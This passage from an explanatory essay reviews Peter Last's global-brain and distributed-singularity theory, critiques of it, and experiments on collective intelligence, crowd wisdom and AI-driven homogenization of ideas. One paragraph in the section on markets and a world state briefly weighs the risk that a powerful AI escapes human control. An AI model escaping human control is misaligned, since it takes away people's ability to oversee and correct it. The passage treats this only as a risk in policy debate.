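Last wants the measure to reflect how well a society uses information for a purpose, but the ratio is the same no matter whose purpose it is. The kingdom scores 10 whether the king feeds everyone or keeps the grain for his army. Last writes that both the United States and Islamic State gave first priority to using information technology to secure their energy supply. He also writes that the US National Security Agency used its growing technical capacity to spy on citizens, which he considers a loss for democracy. So the formula may help to explain why some large systems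 survive, but it gives no reason to expect the next such system to be better for people.

### Farming came first

The Internet is well ahead of solar power, and Last takes this as a good sign for his forecast. He writes that a new medium has always come before the stabilization of a new energy source. Printing fits this pattern well, since Gutenberg was printing books in the 1450s and Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712.

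Farming is a much worse fit. People were growing crops by about 9000 BC, but the earliest known writing, from Uruk in what is now Iraq, dates from about 3300 BC. That gap is longer than the time since writing appeared. The energy source also came first with hunting. In Last's account, our ancestors began to eat much more meat about two million years ago, and language developed gradually after that.

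The word "stabilization" matters because Last claims only that writing came before farming was secure on a large scale, not that it came before the first farms. But he gives no separate test of when an energy source has become stable, so one could easily date stability from the arrival of the medium. Çatalhöyük, a farming settlement of several thousand people in what is now Turkey, lasted for over a thousand years without writing. The Inca, one of Last's own examples of a vast agricultural empire, governed around ten million people with records on knotted cords. One could count the cords as a kind of writing, but that would reduce the theory to the unsurprising claim that large states keep records.

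China poses a different problem for the pairing of medium and fuel. Last notes that printing began there by 713 and movable type in 1041. Chinese ironworks were also burning large amounts of coal in the eleventh century. Yet the industrial transition came about seven centuries later, in England. Last attributes the difference partly to printing's much deeper effect on Europe. If he is right, the pairing is not enough, and something else decided the outcome.

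Even if the medium had come first in all three cases, that would prove little, because chance alone would produce that result one time in eight. Last also chose the cases knowing how they had turned out. He could have counted the telegraph or television as a new medium, and oil or electricity as a new energy source, but he treats telecommunications as part of the age of print and fossil fuels.

In 2020, Jaeweon Shin and colleagues ran a fairer test, using a database of several hundred past societies to compare size and record-keeping across all of them. They found that societies usually grew first, then got better at handling information, and only then could grow much larger. This supports Last's view that big societies need better media, but it suggests that people develop a new medium because their society has already outgrown the old one.

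### What is distributed and what is singular

The phrase "distributed singularity" comes from the subtitle of a book chapter, *Global Brain* (Last, 2020). Last writes that the global brain could in future coordinate everything civilization needs to function, and solve planetary problems that today's governments and international bodies cannot. Thinking and control would be spread across the network, so no single AI or world government would be in charge.

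The singular part is the jump to a new level of organization. This is a milder idea than the hyperbola that becomes infinite on a certain date. In 2015 Last had described each transition as an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply between two fairly flat stretches. A simple example is

$$x(t) = \frac{100}{1 + 99 \times 2^{-t}}$$

The curve starts at 1 and reaches about 2, 4 and 7.5 in the first three periods. It passes 50 before the seventh and then flattens below 100. Anyone who measured only the first three periods would see nearly steady doubling and could easily predict that it would continue forever.

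Last took the curve from "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", a paper by the physicist Theodore Modis. Modis also wrote a chapter for the volume in which Last's appeared. In *Fresh Look at the Global History*, a review of that volume, Harper (2020) reports that Modis dismissed forecasts of a singularity as "pure speculation". Korotayev, one of the volume's editors, was closer to Last. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, thinks that the date at which the old hyperbolic trends become infinite is more likely to mark an inflection point, the steepest point on an S-curve, after which global change slows down. If he is right, people living through a singularity would notice very rapid change and then, some decades later, a calmer world with different institutions.

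Last promises that people in this world would have more freedom and opportunity than at any time in evolutionary history. If machines provided food, shelter and care, people could spend their lives on learning and on each other. But a network able to coordinate everything civilization needs would also be very hard to leave. People can switch shops, and a few manage to live without banks. If a single system allocated water, electricity and medicine, few people could actually leave it, so it would matter a great deal who could change its rules.

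### A commons for the whole world

Last answers that the users should change the rules themselves. In *Global Commons in the Global Brain* (Last, 2017), he proposes networks that neither states nor markets would run. A *commons* is a resource that a community shares and manages, such as a village pasture. Last's commons would cover basic needs like water, food, housing, health care and education.

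P2P Foundation's *Global Brain as Mechanism for the Global Commons* includes a long excerpt in which Last divides the commons in two. The *automated commons* would consist of machines that provide the basics, such as farms that run without workers. Nobody would own them, and everyone could use what they produce. The *collaborative commons* would consist of people who exchange skills and help through offer networks, with reputation in place of money. Last thinks this requires less of human nature than communism did, since people would share resources without having to live in communes or feel solidarity with the whole species.

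Last turns to Elinor Ostrom to work out how people could run such a thing. Ostrom was an American political scientist who studied communities that had managed shared resources for generations. In one of her cases, the Swiss Alpine village of Törbel, rules dating from 1517 allow each villager to send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as he can feed through the winter. Anyone can count cows, so cheating is easy to spot, and an official could fine offenders and keep half of the fine. The villagers deal with free riders this way without a landlord and with little help from the state.

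But Törbel also kept outsiders off the pasture, which a global commons can't do because it includes everyone. The communities Ostrom studied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) had between 50 and 15,000 members. She thought larger systems could work in nested layers, with villages managing pastures and councils of villages managing rivers. This would suit a distributed system quite well, though somebody at the top would still have to settle disputes between continents. Some shared projects, such as Wikipedia, do work worldwide, but reading an article leaves no less for other readers, whereas insulin or farmland used by one person is unavailable to another.

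Last acknowledges these difficulties. He lists scarce resources, the need for an institution to maintain the system, and owners whose goals are the opposite of his, and he says he cannot solve them all in one paper. The owners seem the hardest problem. Last wants multinational corporations to become commons institutions, but their shareholders will not give them away, and only states have ever taken over large companies against their owners' will. He hopes to make the change gradually, through democratic discussion, but a government would probably have to pass a law to take over the corporations, and he would then have to trust it to give up control of them.

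Last borrows Heylighen's idea of *guided self-organization*, in which people set up programmes and institutions that steer the network a little but leave it free to find its own solutions. This is sensible as far as it goes. Cities do it when they lay out streets and let people choose what to build along them, though that still requires a city government.

### Against markets and a world state

Last wanted a third way because he disliked both political programmes he saw among people who expected a singularity from AI. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who made the idea famous, described market competition as the main force behind technology. Last read this as advice to wait while capitalism delivers utopia, and objected that markets turn basic necessities into commodities.

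Last also criticizes Bostrom, who spoke at the United Nations in 2015 about the dangers of advanced AI. In P2P Foundation's *From Ephemeralization and Stigmergy to the Global Brain*, Last argues that if people think only about the danger of a superintelligence, they will want rigid control over the technology. Small elite groups would then hold that control, perhaps through a world state that develops AI in secret and stops everyone else from developing it openly.

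This is an unfair reading of Bostrom in 2015, because his speech was about risks and did not propose a secret world state, and he had written in *Superintelligence* that the benefits of superintelligence should go to all of humanity. It was better as a prediction, since in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) Bostrom considered worldwide surveillance and much stronger global government as protection against inventions that would let a few people destroy civilization.

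AI could still be dangerous even if concentrating control of it is dangerous too. Sharing the technology widely helps if the worst risk is that an elite uses AI to dominate everyone else. But if the worst risk is that a powerful AI escapes human control, sharing gives more people the chance to make the fatal mistake. Both risks could be serious, and Last's argument mainly addresses domination by an elite. The technology has also become concentrated for reasons other than fear. A handful of companies make the most capable models, largely because so few can afford the chips.

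### The fourth transition in 2026

Last wrote in 2015 that the first half of this century might bring a fundamental disruption of the nation-state and the rise of higher forms of organization. In *Global Commons in the Global Brain*, he also thought that robots, AI and networked devices could cause large-scale disruption of labour by about 2020 to 2025, along with growing inequality.

The COVID-19 pandemic caused the largest disruption of labour in those years. The International Labour Organization estimated that the world lost working hours equal to about 255 million full-time jobs in 2020. Employment then recovered, and world unemployment was around 5% in 2024 and 2025, lower than when Last wrote. The very richest did pull further ahead, but rising share prices explain much of this, and it is hard to say how much is due to automation. AI has improved so much since Last wrote that his predictions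 may still come true, though later than he expected.

The three parts of his longer forecast have fared very differently. The Internet has spread much as he expected. Most people were offline when he wrote, and about three quarters are online now.

Solar power has grown faster than many experts expected. It supplied about 1% of the world's electricity in 2015 and nearly 9% in the first half of 2025, when renewables generated more than coal for the first time, according to the energy research group Ember. Solar output has been doubling about every three years. If that continued, it would reach half of today's electricity supply around 2033, but growth that follows an S-curve eventually slows, so this projection may not hold. Electricity is also only about a fifth of the energy people use, and fossil fuels still provide roughly four fifths of the total supply, almost the same share as in 2015.

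Solar energy is also less distributed than it looks. A family can put panels on its own roof, but factories in China make more than 80% of the world's panels. Solar energy has so far given China a strong position in world trade, whereas Last expected it to support a system beyond the nation-state.

There is little sign of the control that was supposed to come next. The European Union, which Last mentions as a possible model, has a budget of about 1% of its members' income, while their national governments spend about half of that income. Britain left the Union in 2020, and the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026. The world's governments spent $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, about 700 times the regular budget of the United Nations. States have also found the Internet useful. India has given more than 1.3 billion people a digital identity number, which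 helps it pay benefits directly and would help any government keep track of its citizens.

Last argued that people's opinion of their governments was at a low point worldwide. This is weak evidence for a coming transition, since people who distrust their government often vote for a politician who promises to make the nation stronger.

Last wrote that metasystem transitions depend on new control systems and are defined by them, so without one the fourth transition has not happened yet. He could still argue that a transition takes time and that the controls come last. His forecast is hard to refute because he left the form of the new control open, asking whether the future would bring regulation by a body like the United Nations, closer cooperation between states, a breakup into stronger local governments, or something entirely new. One of these will probably happen to some extent whether or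 not his theory is true. In 2017 he conceded that global institutions appeared to be "totally non-existent", and he blamed national egos that were too big for a converging world.

### A dialectical turn

From about 2018, Last wrote less about energy and more about the people doing the forecasting. He drew on Hegel's dialectics, in which thought develops by working through its own contradictions, and on the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. He argued that scientists usually describe the universe as if from outside, but that people inside it would create a singularity, and that what they want and imagine helps determine what happens.

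His example is Kurzweil, whose fear of death, on Last's reading, led to a vision of immortality that inspired other people to build AI. Last uses three of Lacan's terms for the steps. The *imaginary* is the theory or dream, the *symbolic* is what people do because of it, and the *real* is what results. In other words, a prediction can help cause what it predicts. The history of the AI company DeepMind gives this some support, since its founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference on the singularity in 2010. But Last's argument is also a problem for his earlier theory, because if ideas steer history this much, the regular sequence of media and fuels becomes a poor guide to the future.

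In *Symbolic Orders and the Structure of Universal Internalization*, Last makes a related criticism of Big History, the field that tells a single story from the Big Bang to the present. He says its historians remain outside observers and so cannot fully explain how language and culture develop. He has also speculated that observers might help constitute the laws of physics, in a loop that joins the Big Bang to a future singularity. It is hard to think of an observation that would count against this conjecture.

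Last (2020) combined the two halves of his work in *Global Brain Singularity*. The book presents the global brain singularity as a future metasystem with a more coherent order than today's civilization. It covers universal history, then the politics of the commons, and finally the divided human mind.

The philosophy also changes what he means by freedom. Last calls the freedom to do whatever one wants "juvenile" and contrasts it with a mature freedom, the "recognition of necessity", a phrase that goes back to Friedrich Engels's reading of Hegel. For Last, the necessity is that humanity must organize as a species. Accepting necessity can help a sailor who works with the wind, but people agree about the wind's direction much more readily than about what history requires. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers who claim to know people's true interests can call obedience freedom.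 Last wants direct democracy, which offers some protection, though a majority can also claim to know people's true interests.

He has since made philosophy his main occupation. According to Sublation Media, he published *Systems and Subjects* in 2023 and founded Philosophy Portal, an online school that teaches foundational texts. The global brain still appears in his work. In 2023 Philosophy Portal taught a course on Hegel's *Science of Logic* and held a conference called "Logic for the Global Brain", and later released an anthology of the same name that grew out of both.

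### Over by 1918

Cosma Shalizi, an American statistician, thinks the singularity has already happened. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he identifies it with the industrial revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and writes that it was over by the close of 1918. He calls this a "semi-crank pet notion", but the argument is serious.

Shalizi lists what people expect of a singularity and finds that all of it has already happened. Technology grew exponentially and in ways that even geniuses could not foresee. Daily life, thought and society changed beyond recognition. Distance shrank, as news that had taken about ten days to cross the Atlantic by steamship took only minutes by telegraph once engineers completed a lasting cable in 1866. People became dependent on machines. Markets and modern bureaucracies also appeared, which are vast information-processing systems that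 no human mind controls and that keep drawing more of the world into themselves.

That is nearly a distributed singularity, and under Last's own theory, the same period is a metasystem transition. If that period qualifies, a singularity can leave the world full of rival nation-states and need not bring the freedom Last promises. Shalizi writes that markets and bureaucracies treat people "like straw dogs", figures the ancient Chinese made for rituals and then threw away.

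Shalizi's date for the singularity is harder to defend. World output per person has grown more than fivefold since 1913. About a tenth of China's people lived in towns and cities in 1949, and about two thirds do now, so for them nearly all of the upheaval came after the singularity had ended by his dating. Vinge also thought the singularity had to begin with an intelligence greater than the human kind, whereas Shalizi says that markets and bureaucracies are not even intelligent in the way we experience intelligence. An AI that outdoes people at science would therefore be new, even if much else about the singularity has already happened.

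His view of how people fare is also too bleak over the long run, since world life expectancy has risen from a little over 30 years in 1900 to about 73. But the new networks did not cause this by themselves. Liverpool in the 1840s was one of the best-connected ports on Earth, yet a child born there could expect to live less than 30 years. Life expectancy there rose later, after the city built sewers and brought in clean water, which took acts of Parliament and a lot of public money.

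## Tests of whether large networks think, 2010 to 2026

Last and Heylighen expected people to solve problems together more effectively when they were better connected. Since about 2010, psychologists and network scientists have tested parts of this idea in experiments, mostly with groups small enough to fit around a table.

### A general factor for groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They put strangers into 40 groups of three, which worked together for up to five hours. Each group solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, negotiated over limited resources and finally played checkers against a computer.

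Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, though the average correlation was only 0.28. Factor analysis measures how much of the variation between groups a single underlying score could account for. With k tasks and an average correlation of r, that share is roughly

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

For five tasks this gives 42%, close to the 43% that Woolley and colleagues found, whereas five unrelated tasks would give 20%. They called the underlying score c. A group's c correlated with its success at checkers at 0.52, while its members' average intelligence correlated with that success at only 0.18. With 40 groups, however, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.1 to almost 0.5. A second experiment with 152 groups of two to five people gave similar results.

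Across both experiments, c was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26). It was lower where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women scored higher, largely because the women did better on the eyes test. Motivation and satisfaction made no significant difference.

Critics doubt that the factor exists. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, argued that the evidence was not yet sufficient, partly because a few groups that made little effort on any task could produce the pattern on their own. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. *g versus c*, a review of 19 samples with 1,359 groups, soon raised a harder problem. It found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, but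 every attempt by independent researchers had wholly or partly failed.

In the same year, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and reported strong support for a general factor. The way a group worked together was the best predictor of its score, and according to Carnegie Mellon University it mattered about twice as much as the members' individual skill. But Woolley and Malone co-wrote the paper, so the pooled result does not resolve the complaint about independence. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) analysed a dataset of the same size and found that a hierarchy of three factors (memory, attention and reasoning) fits it well.

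The critics' figures partly support Woolley. Across eight samples that included a further task, c predicted performance on that task at 0.26, half the original figure, while the members' average intelligence predicted it at only 0.06. So how people work together seems to matter a good deal in small groups, whether or not one number can sum it up.

### From five people to eight billion

These results would support the global brain hypothesis if they held for the whole network, but there are several reasons to think they do not. *Collective intelligence in teams*, a review of this research, excludes crowds because they belong to a different level of analysis.

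Equal turn-taking is the clearest case of a practice that works in a small group but not for all of humanity. Five people can each speak for a minute in five minutes. If all 8.3 billion people took turns speaking for one second each, a single round would take about 263 years. A global conversation must therefore leave most people unheard at any moment, and someone or something has to choose whom the others hear. Nobody needs to make that choice in a group of five, so the small-group experiments do not show how to make it well.

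The members of a laboratory group also share a goal, because the experimenter has set them a task, whereas much of the disagreement in the wider world is about which task to work on.

Applying the factor c to the whole world also poses a statistical problem, because c is a pattern across many groups and there is only one world. Researchers could compare countries, or compare the world with itself in different decades, but the results would reflect wealth, luck and the difficulty of the problems as well as intelligence.

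Results are mixed even for groups that work online instead of face to face. One experiment with groups that communicated only by computer found no general factor of collective intelligence. But *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* reports that the ability to judge other people's mental states predicts collective intelligence equally well online and face to face.

### Guessing in company

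Experiments on crowds come closer to the right scale. The average of many people's guesses is often more accurate than most of the individual guesses, because guesses that are too high offset those that are too low. Francis Galton reported this in 1907, using guesses of an ox's weight at a country fair. On the Internet, though, people usually see what others think before they make up their own minds.

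In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how seeing other people's guesses affects a crowd's estimates. They sat 144 Zurich students in cubicles, in sessions of 12, and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for being close. Between rounds, the students saw nothing for some questions, the average guess for others, and everyone's guesses for the rest.

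Students who saw the others' guesses moved their own closer to them, but the crowd as a whole did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the range of guesses, or outside it, and the students grew more confident.

A simple identity, known as the diversity prediction theorem, shows what is going on. If the guesses are x₁ to xₙ, their mean is x̄ and the truth is θ, then

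$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\theta)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The crowd's error equals the average individual error minus the diversity of the guesses. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 60, 100 and 170, so that the mean is 110. They then see the mean and move towards it:

| | Guesses | Crowd's squared error | Average individual squared error | Diversity |
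|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60, 100, 170 | 100 | 2,167 | 2,067 |
| Halfway to the mean | 85, 105, 140 | 100 | 617 | 517 |
| Nine tenths of the way | 105, 109, 116 | 100 | 121 | 21 |

The crowd's error is the same in every row, but by the last row all three people's answers are above the true one and nearly equal. An outsider who consulted them would wrongly take their agreement as strong evidence.

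However, the table also shows that if diversity falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the average person must have become more accurate. The title of the Zurich paper obscures this, but a reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed it. Social influence therefore helps people who act on their own opinion, but it can hurt a government that asks twelve advisers and treats them as independent. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) also calls the Zurich result surprising, because earlier experiments had found that statistical feedback or arguments improved people's estimates.

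### Who is in the middle

*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes a larger experiment that Becker had published the year before with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola. They recruited 1,360 people online, placed most of them in networks of 40, and asked questions such as how many calories a plate of food contained. Each person guessed, saw the average guess of their neighbours in the network, and could revise twice. In some networks everyone had the same number of neighbours, while in others one randomly chosen person had far more than the rest.

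Their model of how people revise is a weighted average:

$$x_i(t+1) = \alpha_i\,x_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\,\bar{x}_{\text{neighbours}}(t)$$

Here α is the weight a person gives to their own guess. If α is unrelated to accuracy, an egalitarian network converges on the original mean, as in the table. But people whose first guess was good changed it less, even after Becker took into account that they were already closer to their neighbours. In the example above, if the person who guessed 100 keeps that guess while the other two move halfway, the mean falls from 110 to about 108.

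In the egalitarian networks, the error of the mean guess fell by 10% and the average person's error by 23%, even though the guesses became 43% less diverse. People in a control group could revise their guesses but saw nobody else's. They improved by only 3%, and their mean did not improve significantly.

In the networks with a hub, the error of the mean fell by 43% when the hub's first guess pulled the others towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled them away. On average there was no reliable gain. These results favour a network without a centre, whereas in the old card experiments with five people, groups with a hub did best. The two results are compatible because the card players had to combine scattered facts, which a hub could do, whereas Becker's participants all saw the same picture.

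But the gain may not be general. In a later experiment with financial forecasts, Becker found that individuals improved but the group mean did not. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 people. They concluded that the shape of the network does not by itself determine whether a group improves, because its effect also depends on how the initial guesses are distributed.

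When students in Zurich were asked for Switzerland's population density, which was 184 people per square kilometre, their average answer was 2,644 because a few guessed far too high. Over all six questions, the ordinary mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21% of cases. With guesses like those, copying one person at random would usually be more accurate than using the equally weighted average. Lorenz and colleagues got good results from the crowd only with the geometric mean, which reduces the pull of very large numbers (for 10 and 1,000 it is 100, while the ordinary mean is 505). The crowd's accuracy therefore depended partly on the averaging method, which someone outside the crowd chose.

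### Ten people's worth of wisdom

Even the geometric mean was too low on all six questions, by 12% to 55%. Asking more Zurich students would not have fixed this, because they tended to guess too low.

The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose that each person's guess is typically off by 20, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average of n guesses is then

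$$20\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

| People | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 14.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 14.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 6.3 | 14.1 |

If people's errors are independent, a large enough crowd can reach any level of accuracy. With a correlation of only 0.1 between their errors, the crowd's error never falls below 6.3, and going from a hundred people to a million barely reduces it. A crowd of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent people, where ρ is the correlation, so it is worth at most ten people at 0.1 and two at 0.5. Connecting the remaining quarter of humanity to the Internet would therefore do little for this kind of accuracy, and the harm from people reading the same sources could easily outweigh the gain.

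Networks can search as well as average guesses. When people search for something that is easy to recognize once found, such as a proof or a software fault, one success is enough and the errors need not cancel. Diversity still matters. If a thousand people each have an independent 1% chance of finding the answer, at least one of them almost certainly will, but if they all try the same idea, the chance is only 1%.

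### Build-a-Breeze Castle

It therefore matters whether people who consult the same AI systems begin to think alike. A model with hundreds of millions of users has more neighbours than any hub in Becker's networks. In 2025 Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch re-examined experiments in which people brainstormed with or without ChatGPT. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Almost all the ideas produced with ChatGPT overlapped with others, while everyone who worked without it had a distinct idea. Nine people using ChatGPT independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

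Different models often give similar answers and make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. Also in 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver." Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on multiple-choice tests. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If there are four options, they would match by chance a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors.

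Shared AI can also make one culture's writing more like another's. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues asked people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival, and found that AI suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more American in style.

The largest study so far, published by Qianyue Hao and colleagues in *Nature* in January 2026, covered 41 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI-assisted research as a whole covered a range of topics nearly 5% narrower, and its authors engaged less with one another's work. Much of this research used older forms of machine learning, which need large datasets, so the narrowing may reflect scientists moving to subjects with plenty of data more than chatbots giving them the same ideas. The scientists also chose whether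 to use AI, so AI may not have caused all of the differences between the two groups.

AI can also increase variety. In an experiment by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, more than 800 people from over 40 countries thought of unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing earlier ideas. When many of those earlier ideas came from an AI, the whole collection became more diverse, though no more creative. How people use AI seems to matter a good deal. These participants saw the AI's ideas mixed with other people's and had to add their own, whereas each person in the toy experiment could get a finished answer from the same source.

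Similar answers from an AI are a problem only when they are wrong, because few people are then left to notice the error. A billion people who learn from an AI that antibiotics do not work on viruses are better off, even though they all now believe the same thing.

### No reason to expect the best

Heylighen trusted self-organization to strengthen the connections that work. Bak-Coleman, Alfano and colleagues (2021), a group of 17 researchers from fields including biology, psychology and climate science, see little basis for that trust. In *Stewardship of global collective behavior*, they point out that natural selection first shaped how information moves between people, and that communication technology increasingly does so now.

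Their argument starts with animals. A school of fish turns away from a predator together, although hardly any of the fish have seen it. The rule each fish follows works because countless schools with worse rules were eaten. In a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Study of social media collective behavior should be a crisis discipline*, the researchers write that human social habits also had a long time to develop, but in small bands of hunter-gatherers who talked and gestured about local problems. No comparable process has selected the rules that determine what three billion people see on a platform. Companies choose those rules, mostly for commercial reasons, and change them within months. Heylighen and Campbell made much the same point about world society in 1995.

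In the University of Washington's *Communication technology, study of collective behavior must be 'crisis discipline,' researchers argue* (2021), Joseph Bak-Coleman says we have adopted technology that changes behaviour worldwide "without a theory of what will happen". He and his co-authors want the study of collective behaviour to become a crisis discipline, like medicine or conservation biology, in which people must often act before they fully understand the problem.

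The argument refutes the idea that a connected world will automatically be wise, but it does not show that the world has become less wise. Many things that nobody selected for, such as reading, turned out well. The proposed remedy is also risky, because regulators who act on poor theories can do harm, and whoever "stewards" public discussion gains power over it. Letting outside researchers run experiments on the platforms would be a more modest start. Becker's network experiments show that this kind of research is possible, and that a result can fail to reappear when the question changes.

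### A planet that knows what it is doing

Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, approach the question from astrobiology, the study of life in the universe. They ask what a civilization must be like to last long enough for distant astronomers to notice it. They define planetary intelligence as acquiring and using collective knowledge at the scale of a whole planet, in a way that is integrated into how the planet's systems work. According to the University of Rochester, where Adam Frank teaches, they call this a thought experiment.

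They look for five properties. Behaviour should emerge at the planetary scale that the parts do not have. Networks should link the parts and carry information that is meaningful to the system because it helps the system survive. The whole should adapt to changing conditions. It should also be autopoietic, or self-producing, a term Heylighen had already applied to global society.

Frank and colleagues divide a planet's possible history into four stages:

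| Stage | Example | What life or technology does to the planet |
|---|---|---|
| Immature biosphere | Earth in the Archean, over 2.5 billion years ago | Too little feedback to change it strongly |
| Mature biosphere | Earth after the Proterozoic, from about 540 million years ago | Life and planet shape each other, which may keep conditions stable |
| Immature technosphere | Earth today | Technology changes the planet strongly, without regard to its own survival |
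| Mature technosphere | None known | People deliberately adjust the feedback to keep the whole system stable and productive |

They place present civilization in the third stage because its effects on the planet, such as the warming caused by burning coal, are mostly unintended. In a mature technosphere, knowledge of such effects would change the behaviour that causes them.

Their best example of this already happening is the ozone layer. In 1974 two chemists in California worked out that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy it. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases. Every country has since joined the agreement, and the layer is slowly recovering. This example does very well on the test for a single system at the start of this reference, because knowledge from a few places changed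 what people did everywhere. The ozone layer would almost certainly have fared worse without that exchange.

Frank and colleagues still call it only a "nascent" case, because individual governments made the decisions. That seems too strict. Neurons also act individually, and it is hard to see what global result would count if decisions made by the parts ruled it out. Climate change is a better reason to call civilization immature. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, and it has risen from about 315 parts per million to more than 420. People have had this knowledge for decades and have made only partial use of it.

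One reason may be that a collective can lack consistent preferences even when all its members have them. Frank and colleagues raise this difficulty, citing a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose three countries must choose between sea walls, solar power and irrigation. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers solar, then irrigation, then walls, and the third prefers irrigation, then walls, then solar. Two of the three countries prefer walls to solar, two prefer solar to irrigation, and two prefer irrigation to walls, so voting on two options at a time could go round forever. Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings of three or more options can avoid every problem of this kind while meeting a few reasonable conditions. Groups can still agree, as countries did on protecting the ozone layer, partly because substitutes for the chemicals that damaged it turned out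 to be cheap.

The scheme's weakness is that it counts long survival as part of intelligence. A clever person can smoke while knowing exactly what it does. A civilization could likewise understand its situation perfectly and still wreck it because the people who make the decisions do not suffer the consequences, in which case it would need better institutions more than greater intelligence.

### Whether the whole could feel anything

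A network could solve problems without being conscious, that is, without there being anything it is like to be it. Spencer had denied that society has any feeling beyond that of its members. In "If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious" (2015), the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that most philosophers of mind have no good grounds for agreeing with Spencer.

Materialism here is the view that everything, minds included, consists of physical matter, so a brain is conscious because of how its matter is organized. A materialist should accept that aliens built very differently from us could be conscious. Schwitzgebel imagines intelligent squid-like beings whose brains are spread among limbs that can detach and keep exchanging signals. He also imagines woolly creatures that talk and write poetry but have millions of insects in their heads instead of neurons.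 He thinks it would be parochial to deny these beings consciousness because their parts are far apart or are themselves animals.

Schwitzgebel argues that materialists will find it hard to rule out that the United States is conscious. Its parts exchange enormous amounts of information. It watches for threats and responds to them, pursues goals, protects its borders, and keeps records about itself, such as the census. Whatever a materialist might name as the physical basis of consciousness, the country seems to have something like it. Schwitzgebel does not insist that the country is conscious. He thinks that every theory of consciousness has some bizarre consequence, and that this is one of materialism's.

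The argument is strongest against people who think that complex, goal-directed information processing is enough for consciousness. One can reply that the United States is much less unified than it sounds. The squid with detachable limbs holds a conversation, remembers it and changes its mind, while the country does these things only in the sense that some of its officials do. The French philosopher François Kammerer proposed instead that a whole is not conscious if it works only because its parts have thoughts about it. Americans pay taxes and salute the flag because they have a concept of the United States, whereas the insects have no concept of the creature they make up. This distinguishes the country from the insect creature, but it is not obvious why the parts' thoughts should prevent the whole from being conscious.

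Integrated information theory gives a more systematic reason for denying that the country has a mind. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed it from 2004 on, later with Christof Koch. It identifies consciousness with integrated information, written Φ, which is how much of a system's power to influence itself is lost when the system is divided in the way that makes the least difference. Two unconnected computers lose nothing when they are separated, so together they have a Φ of zero. A brain loses a great deal, because some 200 million nerve fibres connect its two halves.

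Under the theory's exclusion rule, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Two people in conversation exchange perhaps 40 bits of information a second, which is tiny compared with what happens inside each head. Each person therefore has a higher Φ than the pair, so the pair is not conscious. On this theory, the same holds for the United States and would hold for a global brain, however intelligent it became.

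Schwitzgebel objects that the rule makes a person's consciousness depend on what happens around them. If people became so closely connected that their country's Φ slightly exceeded that of its citizens, the citizens would immediately stop being conscious, even though they would go on talking and voting as before. Defenders can accept this, and some do accept consequences that sound just as strange, but it is a lot to accept in order to deny that countries are conscious. Turchin would have had particular reason to worry about it, because he hoped that people would one day link their nervous systems directly.

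In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. In 2025 a large experiment that tested it against global workspace theory contradicted key predictions of both. Nobody can calculate Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, for anything large. The calculation requires a search for the division of the system that matters least, and the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* can be divided into two groups in about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways. Nobody has measured Φ for a brain or a country, so the claim that a brain has more integrated information is plausible but rests on an argument about how the two are wired.

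## Superintelligence from networks of AI agents, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, several researchers have argued that superintelligence could arise from many AI programs working together. The networks they describe resemble Heylighen's global brain, except that people do far less of the work.

### Services that stop when the job is done

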